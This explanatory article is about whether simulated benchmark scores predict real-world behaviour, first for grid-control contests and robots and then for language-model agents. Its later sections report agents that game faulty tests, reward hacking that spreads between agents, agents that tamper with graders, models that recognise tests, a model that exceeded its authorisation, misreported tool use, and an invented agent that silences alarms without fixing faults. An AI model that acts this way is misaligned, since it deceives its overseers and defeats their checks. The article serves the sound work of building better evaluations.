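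Developers are now aiming at this faster kind of decision support. A talk at LF Energy's 2026 summit presented reinforcement learning agents that respond immediately after a failure. LF Energy's program describes this as support for control rooms, although the agents trained on a benchmark grid. Search is also getting faster. Inspenet's *50Hertz presents its ToOp software as open source* reports a speed of one billion load-flow calculations per second. If ToOp comes close to that speed in full security studies, learned agents will lose much of their advantage even in real time.

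## Measuring whether a simulated score predicts real performance

No public record shows an L2RPN agent running a real grid, so nobody can compare contest scores with results in a control room. Researchers can still estimate a test's predictive validity, or how well its results predict behavior in use, by changing part of the test and checking whether the scores and ranking change. They can give agents new cases from the same simulator, change the conditions, switch to another simulator, or run the agents on physical equipment.

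### New cases from the same simulator

In 2020, the L2RPN organizers used two sets of 24 hidden weeks. During a feedback phase, teams could repeatedly submit agents and see how long each one survived in each week of the first set. The final ranking used the second set, which contained new weeks of the same kind. Marot and colleagues found that the best teams had similar scores on both sets and finished in the same order, except for UN_aiGridOp, which lost 10 points on the final weeks. They attribute this loss to overfitting.

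A team can lose points this way without memorizing anything. Contestants made more than 2,700 submissions during the feedback phase, or about 40 for each of the 64 teams on the leaderboard. Suppose a team submits ten equally good versions of an agent, and luck shifts each score independently with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest-scoring version will score about 8 points too high on average, and will lose those points on new weeks.

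Fresh weeks correct for lucky selection, but an agent that depends on a fault in the simulator will do equally well on them.

### Conditions outside the training range

One of the two 2020 tracks tested whether agents could handle an unfamiliar power mix. Contestants trained their agents on five mixes with 10 to 30 percent renewables. In the test weeks, the share was 17, 22, 27 or 32 percent. The seven weeks that no agent finished all had 27 or 32 percent.

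Within the range of renewable shares in the training data, at least one agent finished every week that was feasible. Marot and colleagues found that three of the seven weeks no agent finished, two with 27 percent renewables and one with 32, began with so many overloads that no agent could have saved the grid. The other four all appear to have had 32 percent, slightly more than any training data. In those weeks, agents had to carry a large amount of wind and solar power away from one substation, which Marot and colleagues considered difficult but possible.

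The failures at 32 percent could mean that the agents were unprepared for that mix, or that the grid is harder to run with so much renewable power. Training an agent on 32 percent and running it on the same weeks would help separate the two explanations, but no one seems to have published such a test. The results also combine the strengths of several agents, while a grid company would install only one and would need to know how well that agent performs at each share of renewable power.

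Organizers can only test changes that they think of. The line attacks in the other 2020 track cut one older agent's score by two thirds, revealing a weakness that no change in the power mix would have shown.

### A second simulator

The Paris Region contest of 2023 included a "Sim2Real" track, although no real grid was involved. Contestants built their agents with a simple simulator, and the organizers tested them on a more realistic one that the contestants did not know. The agents could then retrain on a few scenarios.

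Artelys reports that its agent, scored without alerts, earned 66.24 on the original simulator, 61.74 on the new one and 63.29 after retraining. Changing simulators lowered the score by 4.5 points, or about 7 percent, and retraining recovered about a third of the loss.

The agent's score would probably have fallen much further if most of it had come from a fault in the original simulator. But a second simulator can't expose a simplification that both share. If neither checks N-1 security, for example, an agent that neglects it can do well on both. Artelys also gives few details of how the simulators differed, so it is hard to judge how demanding the test was. The organizers compared each agent only with itself, so the track was not designed to show whether a different agent would have come first on the new simulator.

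### Physical equipment

Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026), in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, tested agents on physical equipment with a cheap and harmless task, the Atari game Breakout. The player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The researchers used three versions of the task:

- In the simulation, the agent receives the exact screen image, and the game waits for each move.
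- In the camera version, the agent watches a monitor through a camera, but the game still waits.
- In the full version, the game runs on another computer at normal speed. The agent watches through a camera and sends its moves through an emulated keyboard, which holds each key down for 116 milliseconds, the average for human typists.

They converted the game points to a human-normalized score:

score = (agent − random play) / (average human − random play)

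A score of 0 is no better than random play, and 1 matches an average human player. Each result below is the average of the middle half of the scores from 100 test games.

| Agent trained in | Training time | Score in simulation | Score with camera | Score in full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.3 days | 11.6 | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| Camera version | 8.2 days | not reported | 0.65 | not reported |
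| Full version | 19.1 days | not reported | not reported | 0.49 |

The agent trained in the simulation fell from more than 11 times the human level to almost random play. It had already lost its skill in the camera version, where the game still paused until the agent acted, so slow reactions cannot be the main reason. The camera images were slightly blurred, distorted and darker than the originals, which would not trouble a human player.

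The agent probably wasn't exploiting the simulator, although losing the entire advantage would normally suggest that, because moving the paddle under the ball earns points in every version of the game. The agent had learned to play but could not interpret the new images. When a change of setting also alters what an agent sees, researchers need a further check before calling its behavior an exploit. For example, they could retrain only the part of the network that processes images and see how much of the skill returns.

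The Breakout results show that small errors in an agent's observations can matter more than delays. They don't indicate how much an L2RPN score would fall on a real grid, because grid agents receive numbers rather than pictures. Delays could still be dangerous on a grid. Zhou and colleagues point out that real circuit breakers take time to open and close, so an agent that switches several in quick succession without allowing for this could cause a short circuit.

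Physical tests in buildings are closer to the contests, but they are rare. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a review in which only 11 percent of studies on reinforcement learning for buildings included tests in a real building. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026), Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues trained an agent in a simulated copy of a house, then used it without retraining to heat the real, occupied house for part of a winter season. The agent kept the rooms within the comfort limits. This shows that an agent can transfer, but a trial of one agent can't show whether the agent with the best simulated score would also perform best in the real house.

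An agent's simulated and real-world results may not be comparable. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* describes an agent that, in simulation, controlled temperature as well as an ideal predictive controller but used 29 percent more energy. During two months in the real building, it controlled temperature 68 percent better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy. The agent may have transferred well, but these figures don't measure how well, because the researchers compared it with a different controller in each setting.

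### Comparing rankings

A contest can be useful even if every agent does worse in reality, as long as the best agent remains the best. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of agents and *d* is the difference between an agent's two ranks. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated.

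For example, the organizers scored six agents under both sets of 2020 rules, and the contest with line attacks serves here as a proxy for the more realistic setting.

| Agent | Rank without attacks | Rank with attacks | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| lujixiang | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| rl_agent | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| binbinchen | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| zenghsh3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Reconnects lines only | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Does nothing | 6 | 6 | 0 |

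The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/210 = 0.83 for all six agents, but for the top three alone, ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. The higher figure suggests that the contest without attacks predicted the harder one well, but it is higher only because it includes agents that were clearly worse. The squared differences have the same sum in both calculations. For the same reason, ρ would be 0.40 without the two baselines, and 0.97 with five more weak programs at the bottom, in the same order in both contests.

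A grid company would choose among the top agents, so the correlation for all six overstates how well the simulated score would guide that choice. The correlation of −0.5 for the top three is also weak evidence, because three agents can finish in only six orders, and half of those give −0.5 or less. A convincing test would need many good agents.

Spearman's coefficient also ignores how far apart two wrongly ranked agents are in real performance. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) therefore adds a measure called mean maximum rank violation. For each agent, this measure takes the largest gap in real performance between that agent and any other that the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it. It then averages these gaps over all agents.

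In the example, lujixiang and rl_agent are in the wrong order and 16.05 points apart in the contest with attacks, so each contributes 16.05. binbinchen contributes 7.42, its distance from lujixiang, and the other three agents contribute nothing. The average is 6.6 points for all six agents and 13.2 for the top three. Weak baselines make this measure look better too, but it gives some idea of how many points a wrong choice would lose.

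### The robots that slid along walls

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) compared results from a simulated contest, the 2019 Habitat Challenge, with a real robot's performance. Agents in the contest had to reach a given point in an unfamiliar building. The researchers trained nine agents for this task, scanned a laboratory room containing cardboard obstacles, and ran each agent 45 times in the real room and 45 times in a simulated copy. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours.

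A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, whereas a real robot stops when its bumper touches something. The learned agents used the sliding to take shortcuts. The simulator measured each slide as a straight line from start to finish, so a path could appear to go through a wall and be shorter than the shortest possible route. This is a simulator exploit in the strict sense, because the shortcut disappears when sliding is switched off.

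Kadian and colleagues used Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves rather than their ranks. With the contest's settings, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.18 for success rate and 0.603 for a score that also rewards short paths. The researchers then tried 22 combinations of settings. Simulated scores best predicted real ones with sliding switched off and no random errors in the robot's movements. The correlation rose to 0.844 for success rate and 0.875 for the other score, and the number of agent pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from nine to five out of 36.

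Recalculating from the published averages reproduces both of the path score's correlations, apart from rounding. Spearman's coefficient, calculated from the same averages, rises from about 0.70 to 0.90, so the original simulator already ranked the agents fairly well on this score. Success rates predicted real performance much less well, because nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation and their rates barely differed.

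When Kadian and colleagues tested nine agents on a real robot, the three that had trained with sliding averaged a path score of 0.61, and the six that had trained without it averaged 0.55. These results are less dramatic than the paper's statement that agents that exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world". They don't show that sliding was good training, because the groups also differed in how much random movement they had trained with. In a larger set of simulated buildings, switching off sliding lowered the average score by 0.27 points for the three agents and by 0.17 for the other six. The three apparently relied more on sliding, but this did not ruin their performance in the small room where the real robot was tested.

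The improved correlations may be somewhat too high because the researchers chose the settings that worked best for the same nine agents and the same room. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only nine agents. A standard approximation gives 95 percent intervals of −0.55 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.18 and 0.41 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.844. The improvement is more certain than these intervals suggest because both correlations use the same real runs.

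### Later tests with robots

*Out of the Box* (2021) later supported the warning about sliding, reporting that real robots tended to get stuck when they tried to slide along obstacles as they had in simulation. But it also reported that agents trained in simulation could adapt to a real place they had never seen.

Researchers have since made similar comparisons for robot arms. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* introduced a set of simulated tasks called SIMPLER in 2024 and found a strong correlation between simulated and real performance in more than 1,500 paired trials. Jain, Zhang and colleagues report in *POLARIS* that SIMPLER no longer predicts the performance of recent general-purpose agents well. Predictive validity can evidently decline as agents change, so validation on older agents is not enough for new ones.

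Jain and colleagues also found that nearly all agents succeeded 90 to 95 percent of the time in Libero, a widely used simulated benchmark, but ranged from poor to very good on real robots. The Habitat success rates had the same problem. The team then built detailed simulated copies of six real scenes from short videos. Across five agents and 600 real runs, performance in these copies had an average correlation of 0.83 with real performance.

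To get that result, they gave each agent some extra training on simulated examples before testing it in simulation. The real robots ran the original agents, so the two tests used slightly different versions of each agent. Without the extra training, the correlation was too low to rank the agents accurately, but too much training made it worse again.

They also report a correlation of 0.98 with RoboArena, a large ranking based on real robots. That figure comes from only four agents, and the approximation used above puts the lower end of its 95 percent interval at about 0.3.

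Other recent results vary by task:

- *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between its simulated picking tasks and real ones. For opening and closing things the correlation was also positive, but less certain because there were fewer real trials.
- In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), simulation picked the better of two agents in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the agents succeeded 40 and 35 percent of the time on the real robot, but 37.5 and 73.75 percent of the time in simulation.
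- *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) compares five agents over 3,876 episodes and reports a value of 0.60 for Kendall's tau, another measure of rank agreement. If there were no ties, the simulator put two of the ten possible pairs in the wrong order.

*RoboWorld* (2026) found that the correlation with real rankings rose as the number of simulated trials increased. But extra trials only make each agent's score more precise, and five agents still give only ten pairs to compare.

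### How many trials are enough

If an agent has a probability *p* of failing in each scenario, the chance that it gets through *n* independent scenarios without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that such a record leaves open at 95 percent confidence is the one at which this chance is 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Scenarios without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
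|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An agent that survived all 24 weeks of an L2RPN final could still fail in 12 percent of weeks, causing about six blackouts a year. To show that it fails in less than 0.1 percent of weeks, or about once in 19 years, it would have to survive about 3,000 weeks. That would take more than 57 years on a real grid but less than three days in simulation on one machine, even if the agent used the full time allowed in 2020, about 75 seconds per simulated week. The organizers could have run this test for a few finalists, though hardly for thousands of submissions.

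The two best agents of 2021 each failed in 8 of 24 weeks, so each agent's true failure rate could plausibly be from about 18 to 53 percent.

These calculations assume that the scenarios are independent and typical of the conditions the agent will face. The L2RPN organizers chose two weeks from each month to represent a variety of problems, so the share of failed weeks is not a direct estimate of how often an agent would fail over a year. The hidden homes in the 2022 CityLearn contest were not independent tests of how an agent handles weather, because they all had the same weather.

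Even 3,000 perfect weeks in a simulator would only show how often an agent fails in that simulator. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes a way to correct many simulated trials using a few real ones. In a simple version, researchers run an agent from the same starting positions in simulation and in reality, then add the average difference, real minus simulated, to the average score from all the simulated runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80 percent of 2,000 simulated runs. In 50 paired runs, it succeeds 78 percent of the time in simulation and 66 percent in reality. The corrected estimate is 80 − 12 = 68 percent.

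This works well only if the simulator predicts individual runs. If real and simulated results have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of the real results. So the simple version improves on using the 50 real runs alone only when ρ is above 0.5. To raise the correlation, the researchers averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions for each real run.

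The method is much better for measuring average performance than for detecting rare disasters. If an agent fails once in 1,000 real runs, 50 paired runs have only a 5 percent chance of including a real failure.

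## Designing tests of AI agents that predict safe behavior

Language models now work as agents that write software, answer customers and operate computers. Developers test them on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and use a program called a grader to check whether each attempt passes. These tests share many weaknesses with the infrastructure contests and also have some that a grid simulator could not have.

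### Graders that accept the wrong work

In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, an agent serves the customers of an airline and an online shop. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent passes only if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent's replies contain all the information the task calls for. If company policy forbids what a customer wants, the correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing meets the first condition. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, reports that earlier auditors found τ-bench counted empty responses as successes.

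A test that checks only the outcome can also miss a broken procedure, such as when an agent issues the right refund without checking who the customer is. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who found that agents had broken the required procedure in 27 to 78 percent of reported successes. At those rates, an agent with a reported success rate of 80 percent could have done between 18 and 58 percent of its tasks properly.

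Coding benchmarks usually grade an agent's program by running a set of tests, which an incorrect program can pass. *TestJack* (2026) uses one AI agent to examine programs that passed and write new tests that expose faults such as hard-coded answers. Another agent then checks the new tests against the task's instructions to guard against unfair ones.

An agent may also tamper with the grader. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) converts two public benchmarks so that the agent and the grader run with separate privileges. The converted tasks gave the same results as the original graders in 98.7 percent of comparisons and rejected the attacks the researchers tried. Separating privileges can't stop an agent from producing an expected output it already knows instead of writing the code, and anyone can look up the tests of a public benchmark.

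An agent may have access to a test's answer without using it. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026), an audit method called HackDetect looks for evidence that the agent had access to the answer or grader, that it used that access in the run, and that this changed the score. If there is a fair comparison run, HackDetect also calculates the difference between the two scores. These checks closely resemble the test for a simulator exploit.

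### Cheating that spreads between agents

Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade code written just to satisfy that test. An honest agent could report the fault or submit a correct program and fail.

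When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 percent cheated once they had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. The difference between these figures overstates the effect of the teammate's example, because the team instructions also said that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents who saw an empty record and did not receive the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. In another experiment with the same model, one accepted cheat in the record raised the rate from 44 to 96 percent. Both the example and the sentence therefore had large effects, although a test designer might have thought the sentence harmless.

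Rejecting the cheats was of limited help because other agents could still learn from them how to get past the faulty test. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record went on to cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Behavior also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a cheat accepted. The experiments show that a test of one agent can miss behavior that appears in a team. They do not measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because every task had a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

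### Simulated customers and real ones

Language models play the customers in τ-bench. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced them with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, keeping the agent and the grader unchanged, and compared these people with 31 models in the customer's role. The simulated customers were too cooperative and gave most of their information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course instead of complaining. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to real users, the best model scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7.

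Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers create an "easy mode" that inflates agents' success rates. The team grouped the tasks by difficulty and averaged the gap between agents' success rates with simulated and real customers. The gap was 9.6 percentage points when GPT-4o played the customer and 22 points when a model built specifically to sound human did. Separate groups of people differed from one another by 8.1 points. GPT-4o predicted success almost as well as another group of people did, although its overall likeness score was only 71.2, so a simulator's quality depends on what the test is meant to predict.

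Trials in real businesses have been small. Anthropic let a modified version of its model Claude run a shop in its San Francisco office, where it lost money and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, wrote in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its agents were "clearly not ready for managing businesses by themselves", though they handled smaller tasks well. Today's models are much more capable. The shop's customers were also unusual, since employees who enjoy tricking an agent are probably harder to serve than the public, while simulated customers are easier. To measure how simulated results differ from real ones, researchers would have to run the same agent in a simulated shop and a real one with similar goods and customers.

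### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals an agent must work out by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, uses two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other uses a "provider adapter", which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent in the standard setup and 100 percent with the adapter.

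| Model | Standard setup | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The adapter figure for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results page. The page doesn't name the setup, but the figure is too high to be the standard score. The change of setup also reversed the order at the top, with Claude Fable 5.2 first in the standard setup and third with the adapter.

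Memory seems to explain most of the gap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores at six levels of reasoning effort. They ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent in the standard setup and from 96.7 to 99.9 percent with the adapter, so the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score once the model could keep its earlier reasoning.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games when the company switched on two settings. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex use both settings, so customers get the same memory as the tested model, and the higher score is not an exploit. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its argument is sound for anyone who wants to predict how the products will behave. ARC Prize defends the standard setup as a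 like-for-like comparison between companies, and now reports results from both setups.

One worry in the grid contests was that access to the simulator made agents look better than they would be in use. A test that withholds real access has the opposite effect and makes an agent look weaker. Underestimating an agent may be the worse error for safety, since one that seems too weak to cause a certain kind of harm may be able to cause it after release.

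### Forecasts that OpenAI checked after release

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested whether it could forecast a new model's misbehavior from real conversations with an older model. The researchers cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted 20 kinds of misbehavior in these replies and, after the release, in real conversations with the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

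One reason to use real conversations is that models can recognize ordinary tests. The team gave GPT-5.2 complete records of the model's own work and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of those from real use. Exam-style questions and requests for a file named "solution.py" made the tests recognizable.

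A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works. In tests for scheming and reward hacking, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of cases, compared with 0.018 percent in real use. In the continued conversations, all three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

The forecasts were useful but far from exact. For kinds of misbehavior that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 84 percent of the time. OpenAI's older test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On the kinds that both could predict, the new method was right 92 percent of the time and the older test 54 percent. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on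 a logarithmic scale. This correlation probably overstates the method's accuracy, because some kinds of misbehavior are always common and others always rare, much as weak agents at the bottom of a ranking raise a rank correlation.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with a simpler method, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Their forecasts were more accurate for only 11 of the 20 kinds, and were not better on average. They were more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where rates changed substantially. The team fixed the forecasts before looking at the real results but had updated the method after the model's release, so the forecasts were not quite made in advance.

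The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the software in the test and in the product. They estimate that without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

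OpenAI has also built a test from a single past incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. It checks whether a model exceeds its authorization when given a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorized target 48 percent of the time without the product's safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is clear progress on that failure but little evidence about others. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the later GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pleasing AI graders and often drifts beyond its task. The same model had the best alignment result on another benchmark, partly because it asked permission before acting. User reports are not a representative sample, but they can reveal problems that no one had built a test for.

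### State the real-world claim

The evidence from contests and language models suggests an eight-step procedure. In an invented example, a company wants an AI agent to look after its 400 servers at night. The agent can restart programs, undo updates, delete files and move work between servers. The company has about 200 incidents a month.

A test needs a claim that later events could prove wrong. The company writes, "In six months and about 1,200 incidents, working without approval, the agent will cause no more than two customer outages and destroy no customer data." This specifies the place, the period, the agent's authority and the harm, whereas "The agent is good at managing servers" would be too vague. Because the claim is about the agent on night duty, the test agent should have the same memory, tools and instructions. The ARC-AGI-3 scores don't settle which setup to use.

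A limit of two outages in 1,200 incidents is one in 600. The company would need about 1,800 incidents without an outage to show at 95 percent confidence that the agent meets this limit, so it replays 1,800 past incidents in a copy of its system.

### List the simplifications and what each permits

Grid2Op's basic rules did not account for what would happen after a failure, so agents could leave a grid one fault away from an overload. Listing each simplification in a test and the behavior it allows reveals such gaps before anyone looks at a score.

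| Simplification in the copy | What it permits |
|---|---|
| The clock stops while the agent thinks | Slow diagnosis during an outage |
| Spare servers always start | Shutting down a server without checking its spare |
| Simulated staff answer every question at once | Relying on people who may be asleep |
| No other agents use the system | Good behavior that might not survive contact with a colleague's shortcuts |

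The list should include the wording of the instructions, because in Vaid's experiments a single sentence about how acceptance worked made many agents cheat.

### Remove access the agent will lack

The copy of the company's system still contains the reports engineers wrote after each incident to explain how they had fixed it. With these reports, the agent resolves 92 percent of incidents. When the company tests the agent on each incident without the reports written after it, the figure drops to 85 percent. The seven-point difference came from a simulator exploit, like the apparent use of next-day solar data in CityLearn. Reports on earlier incidents can stay, because the agent will also have them in real use.

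Vandergrift and colleagues count a reset that a person carries out on request as part of the real environment. By that standard, the agent may rewind a server by restoring it from a backup if the company really has the backup, and the test should count the time and any lost data against the agent.

Taking away access can make a task impossible. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents under security restrictions, first checks whether a known solution still works under the strictest rules. If it doesn't, the researchers try to write one that complies. The company finds 40 incidents that nobody could fix without access to the payroll database, and for those it counts handing the problem to an engineer as the correct response.

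### Score harm and near misses apart from success

The agent resolves 1,530 of the 1,800 incidents but causes six outages. That is a rate of four per 1,200 incidents, twice the limit in the claim. A single score that added one point for each resolved incident and subtracted 20 for each outage would be 1,410, which would not show that the agent had exceeded the limit.

Harm can also end before the test measures it. In cyber-defense experiments by Bates and colleagues, for example, ordinary rewards did not reflect brief takeovers. The company therefore records the state of its servers continuously, not only when the agent reports that it has finished.

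Near misses provide information about harm that is too rare to appear in the test. The company counts one whenever an action leaves a service without a working spare, so that one more failure would stop it. This applies the N-1 security rule to servers. The agent has 90 near misses. If one in 30 would eventually lead to an outage, they would cause three more outages than the replay showed.

### Include doing nothing and a simple rule

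The empty responses in τ-bench show why every test should include an agent that does nothing. If that agent scores well, the grader is at fault or the tasks are too easy. A simple rule is harder to beat. A carefully tuned rule beat the median entry in the 2022 CityLearn contest, and OpenAI's forecasts were no better on average than assuming no change.

| Agent | Incidents resolved | Outages it caused | Outages it failed to prevent | Near misses |
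|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 540 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Restarts the program once, then calls an engineer | 1,170 | 1 | 14 | 12 |
| AI agent | 1,530 | 6 | 4 | 90 |

Almost a third of the incidents resolve themselves, and the simple rule handles 65 percent, so the AI agent's contribution is the 20 percentage points it adds to the rule's figure. The agent also has the fewest outages in total, ten compared with 15 for the rule, so rejecting it outright could leave customers worse off. But it causes six times as many outages as the rule does. The company could let the agent diagnose every problem and require an engineer's approval for any action that would leave a service without a spare.

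### Test in a second environment

The line attacks in L2RPN revealed weaknesses that did not show up in scores from runs without attacks. The company looks for similar surprises by replaying 600 incidents from a subsidiary that uses different software. Other agents also work there, and they share a log of their actions. In the replay, near misses rise from 5 to 15 percent of incidents.

The software and the log both changed at once, so the company repeats the test with an empty log. Near misses fall to 6 percent. The agent evidently copes with the new software but picks up risky habits from the log, the kind of effect Vaid found. The remedy is to control what agents read about one another's work, and more practice with the software would not have helped.

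### Read what the agents did

Scores alone would not have revealed the L2RPN winner that got around the cooldown, or the simulated robots that slid along walls. The company's engineers read the records of all six outages and of 100 randomly chosen successes. In nine of the 100, the agent had silenced the alarm without fixing the fault. If that share holds for all 1,530 successes, the agent left the fault unfixed in about 140 of them. It would then have resolved about 77 percent of the incidents instead of 85 percent, and its lead over the simple rule would be 12 points instead of 20.

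People would take too long to read every record, so AI systems will have to do much of the reading. Both need to separate faults in the task from ordinary mistakes by the agent, as *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) instructs its auditor to do. The records should come from a source the agent cannot edit. *Who Grades the Agent?* treats the agent's own transcript as untrusted and uses a relay to log every request to the model.

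An agent's written reasoning is helpful evidence, but Vaid notes that it can leave out what caused the behavior. Vaid relies more on experiments that changed only the label on a cheat. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less openly, which would make deception harder to detect.

### Compare forecasts with incidents after release

The company introduces the approval rule, repeats the test and records a forecast of one outage caused by the agent and 42 near misses in the first 1,200 incidents. It also records a naive forecast based on the previous year, when engineers worked alone.

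After two months and 400 incidents, the agent has caused no outage. This means little, because the forecast implied only a third of an outage by then. But the agent has had 37 near misses, compared with the 14 that the forecast implied. The company suspends night work, reads the records and finds that many spare servers do not start, although the copy assumed they always would. The engineers can now correct the copy and repeat the test before an outage happens.

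Without a written forecast, 37 near misses and no outages might have looked like a success. Publishing forecasts would also let outsiders judge a company's tests by how well they had predicted later results. Williams and colleagues recommend that developers report both the forecasts and the results.

### Where the comparison with grid agents breaks down

An L2RPN agent chooses from a fixed set of actions, and Grid2Op rejects anything else, but a language model can write any command or message. *Who Grades the Agent?* warns that an agent may use a permitted service for an unintended purpose, such as looking up a published solution, or may attack the service itself. Nobody can list everything a language-model agent might do, so a company also needs to limit the agent's permissions in case the test missed something.

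Exploits are harder to define when an agent can recognize tests. With a grid agent, researchers can remove a difference between the simulator and reality, run the agent again and attribute the change in score to that difference. With a language model, making the test more realistic also makes it harder for the model to tell that it is being tested. If the server agent silences more alarms in a more realistic copy, it may be responding to the new conditions, or it may no longer suspect a test. Measuring how often the model identifies each version as a test would help separate the two explanations.

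The grid contests could also rely on physics, since the power-flow equations predict where electricity will go even in a layout that nobody has tried. No equation predicts how a customer will react to an email, so testers often have another language model write the response. Williams and colleagues did this for OpenAI's coding agent, using about 120,000 records of employees' work, and asked a model to tell the real continuations from the simulated ones. At first, the judging model mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original conversation, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. A plausible response may still be wrong, though, and can then hide the damage that an action would have done.

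A language model's behavior also depends on what it has just read. In Vaid's experiments, 70 percent of agents cheated again on a new problem when they had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation. Among agents whose first problem came with an empty record, 32 percent cheated. When a new agent took over with only written notes, 39 percent cheated. A test that always begins with a blank conversation may therefore poorly predict how an agent behaves hours into its work.

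Language models have one advantage, because their developers have enormous records of real use, while no L2RPN agent is known to have run a real grid. Outsiders can use public conversations, but Williams and colleagues' forecasts were less accurate with them. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and by a factor of 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data.

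Even these records are of little help with the rarest disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. Grid engineers don't have to wait for rare failures, because they can calculate the effects of losing each component in advance. Testers of language models can also create rare and dangerous situations, but a model is most likely to recognize those as tests.
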